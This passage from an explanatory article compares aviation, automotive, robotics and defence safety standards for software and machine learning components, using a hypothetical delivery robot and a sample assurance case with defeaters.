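| Functions | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Calls between functions | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The top three rows apply to tests of single units, and the other two apply to tests of units working together. The standard doesn't set a percentage. If coverage is too low, the team has to add tests or justify the gap.

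The ASIL depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how easily people could avoid the harm, and how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. This last factor is a crude operational profile. Suppose the robot's team borrowed the scheme for an extra lamp that the robot uses only on rainy nights, and that losing the lamp could lead to a fatal collision that nobody could easily avoid. The hazard would be ASIL C in the dry town, where rainy nights make up 1% of use. If the robot moved to the wet town, where they make up 30%, the hazard would become ASIL D, and MC/DC coverage of the lamp's software would become highly recommended.

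ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for hardware but not for software, which does not wear out. For ASIL D, random hardware faults should cause fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard treats software faults as mistakes that a disciplined process should prevent or find.

### Function points in safety standards

Neither DO-178C's objectives nor ISO 26262's recommended methods for software include function points. ISO 26262 addresses size mainly by recommending limits on it, because small components are easier to understand and test.

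Some teams that follow other industries' safety standards may well use function points to plan their work. But analysts can estimate a failure rate from a function point count only by using very rough averages. The count also has little bearing on what these standards require, which depends on the consequences of a failure, so the robot's braking function needs the same scrutiny whether an analyst counts 14 points or 22.

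### How much the service record proves

Defenders of this practice see coverage as one check in a long process, not as enough to make software reliable by itself. They consider it useful because reviewers can approve a set of tests without noticing that the tests miss a branch. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A, and someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of them. Only four of the 71 concern structural coverage, and most of the rest concern plans, requirements, design, reviews and change control.

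Airliners depend on software developed this way on every flight, and investigators have very rarely traced an accident to code that departed from its requirements. This record is a better argument for the process than any coverage percentage, but it doesn't show that the software meets the official limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If one version of a program flies 100 million hours without such a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three in 100 million hours, which is 30 times the limit.

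It is also hard to tell how much of the record is due to coverage, because there is no comparable fleet whose developers did everything else but left coverage out. Comparing software levels doesn't isolate its effect, because level A software gets both MC/DC and more independent checking than level C software. Designers also tend to give the most critical functions backup channels, and pilots correct some failures before they cause harm. In the experiments described earlier, coverage was often only weakly related to fault detection once the number of tests was fixed, which suggests that its separate contribution may be modest.

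Full coverage offers no protection if the requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused software called MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly. The design allowed a single sensor to trigger MCAS, and a program that implemented this design perfectly could have passed its tests with every branch covered.

The service record provides the least evidence about learned components. No line of the robot's code traces to a requirement to recognise people in dark coats, and processing one photograph executes the whole network. Schumann and He conclude that the code coverage testing prescribed by DO-178C provides no assurance for such algorithms. They want developers to document, version and verify data as carefully as code. The robot's maker could then establish exactly which pictures were used to train the network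 in a given robot, and whether any showed people in dark coats on rainy nights.

### Aviation's plans for machine learning

Aviation's main standard for learned components is still a draft. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, is writing it under two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, now lists the target as 31 December 2026.

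The draft standard described in the slides covers only models that learn from labelled data and do not change in service, and only up to level C. A robot that fails to detect a person could kill them, which would correspond to at least level B. The standard would therefore not cover a comparable function on an aircraft unless its designers made the function less dependent on the network.

They might do this with a separate hand-written rule that stops the robot for anything within one metre, whatever the network outputs. Aviation's rules for system design can allow one part a lower level if an independent part also prevents the accident. Schumann and He mention a similar early standard, ASTM F3269 from 2017, for keeping the flight of unmanned aircraft with complex software within safe bounds.

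Under the draft, conventional software outside the learned part remains subject to DO-178C and its coverage requirements. For the learned part, developers derive requirements for performance and data quality from the system's needs. The committee's slides treat machine learning safety as a matter of performance at set thresholds and acceptable error. Such criteria are closer to a reliability claim than code coverage is. For example, the robot's network might have to output a p above 0.5 for 99.9% of people within four metres. Someone would still have to specify which people, in what weather and in what proportions.

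The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing its own rules. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) calls for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It says authorities should ask whether the data are representative, whether the model is robust and performs well on new data, and whether the validation includes abnormal and extreme conditions. In effect, EASA wants coverage of the data and of the operating domain. It sets no common failure rate, and expects the amount of evidence to match the risk and how far people rely on the system.

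EASA proposed its first AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The rules cover systems that assist or work with people, and they apply to both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The comment period closed in March 2026, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

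Guidance for more autonomous systems is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present, and it took comments on the draft until 12 August.

The conference paper also covers AI tools that engineers use, which could include the language models that write tests. If an engineer independently checks every generated test of the braking rule against the requirements, the tool may not need qualification. If the team relies on the tests without such checks, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

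### Cars, robots and military systems

The robot that missed the woman in the dark coat had no broken part. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this kind of failure in road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation, or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied real traffic. The relevant coverage is therefore that of operating conditions. Developers must also set and justify a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event. The standard explains how to derive a target but doesn't prescribe one for every vehicle.

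ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety process to the collection, labelling and checking of data. Developers are expected to argue that their data sets represent the conditions of use. Here too, they derive their own performance targets from the vehicle's safety needs.

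UL 4600 covers autonomous products that operate without a human driver, and its third edition dates from 2023. Philip Koopman, who objects that updates can invalidate a record of safe miles, led the writing of the first version. The standard requires a safety case, an assurance case about safety. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for developers to address, and they must argue that their testing covers the relevant hazards and the operating domain. Developers also choose indicators with thresholds, and crossing a threshold in service would show that a claim in the safety case was false. The standard does not prescribe a number of miles or a maximum failure rate.

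The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand a system. It describes code coverage as important for software components, but not necessarily an indication of whether the entire system has been tested adequately. Because the possible conditions can combine in billions or trillions of ways, the guidebook recommends statistical test design, simulation, and automated searches for the limits of safe behaviour.

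Testers can measure progress by plotting major failures, losses of control or wrong decisions over time and extrapolating the trend. The department warns that most models of this kind ignore changes in the environment. A curve fitted in the dry town would therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate in the wet one. The guidebook, which is advisory, also recommends isolating critical code from the rest so that minor changes need less testing. Isolation would not help with a retrained network, because the braking decision depends on the network.

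| Document | Status in October 2026 | Coverage | Quantitative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Published in 2011 | Code | None for software |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Code | Failure rates for hardware only |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due by the end of 2026 | Code for conventional parts; quality requirements for data | Performance requirements set for each system |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposal, with responses to comments pending in September | Data and operating domain | Performance appropriate to the function |
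| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Operating domain | Validation target set by the developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Data and operating domain | Targets set by the developer |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Hazards and operating domain | Indicators chosen by the developer |
| Defense Department guidebook | Published in September 2025 | Code for components; operating conditions for the system | Failure trends against the programme's own goals |

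### An assurance case for the robot

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The team starts with the claim it wants to establish and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Here is a short case for the delivery robot, marked to show which step still relies on judgement.

```
MAIN CLAIM
In the dry town, release 7 fails to brake for a person
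in at most one encounter in 10,000.

    *** JUDGEMENT: claims 1 to 4 are enough to accept this. ***

    1. The braking rule meets its requirements.
       Evidence: tests traced to requirements, all passed;
       100% MC/DC coverage.

    2. The tests covered a broad range of operating conditions.
       Evidence: all 720 pairs of conditions tested, all passed.

    3. The failure rate was within the limit during a street trial.
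       Evidence: 29,956 encounters without a failure.

    4. Service will resemble the trial.
       Evidence: same release, same streets,
       rainy nights no more than 1% of encounters.
```

Only claim 3 supplies a failure rate. The other evidence covers conditions that the trial could easily miss. For example, the rangefinder may never freeze in 29,956 encounters, but a test written from a requirement can make it freeze. Testing every pair of conditions also ensures that the robot has met a person in a dark coat at night, even if none walked past during the trial.

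Claim 4 has to limit the weather conditions because the trial included only about 300 encounters on rainy nights, which is too few to support the main claim if such nights become more common.

The Department of Defense recommends that teams also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, and respond to each.

| Claim | Possible defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|
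| 1 | The requirement is wrong, because the robot needs 6 metres to stop on wet paving | Measure stopping distances and correct the rule |
| 2 | The simulator leaves out the glare of headlights on wet paving | Repeat a sample of the tests on a real street |
| 3 | Reviewers overlook the same people as the network | Check the recordings against a thermal camera |
| 4 | An unusually wet winter brings more rainy nights | Record the weather and suspend night deliveries if the share passes 1% |

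The team has to report test results as well as coverage. If the robot misses a woman in a dark coat in one of the tests, coverage of pairs is still 100%, but the result contradicts the main claim. If the developers then retrain the network and call it release 8, they would have to repeat both the tests and the trial.

The Department of Defense lists combining the confidence in the separate claims among the method's difficulties. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true depends on whether they can be false together. It is 80% (100% − 4 × 5%) if at most one can be false, and 95% if they can only be false together. The assessor also can't take the 95% for claim 3 straight from the trial, because a statistical confidence level is not the probability that the claim is true.

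A well-presented safety case can also be wrong. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

The person who approves the robot must similarly judge whether the list of defeaters is complete and whether next year's streets will be enough like those in the trial. Someone with no stake in the launch is more likely to notice what is missing. Failures in service can show that the judgement was wrong. A robot exactly at the limit would have three or more failures in its first 5,000 encounters only about 1.4% of the time, so a company that sees three should withdraw the main claim and stop the robots until it knows why.
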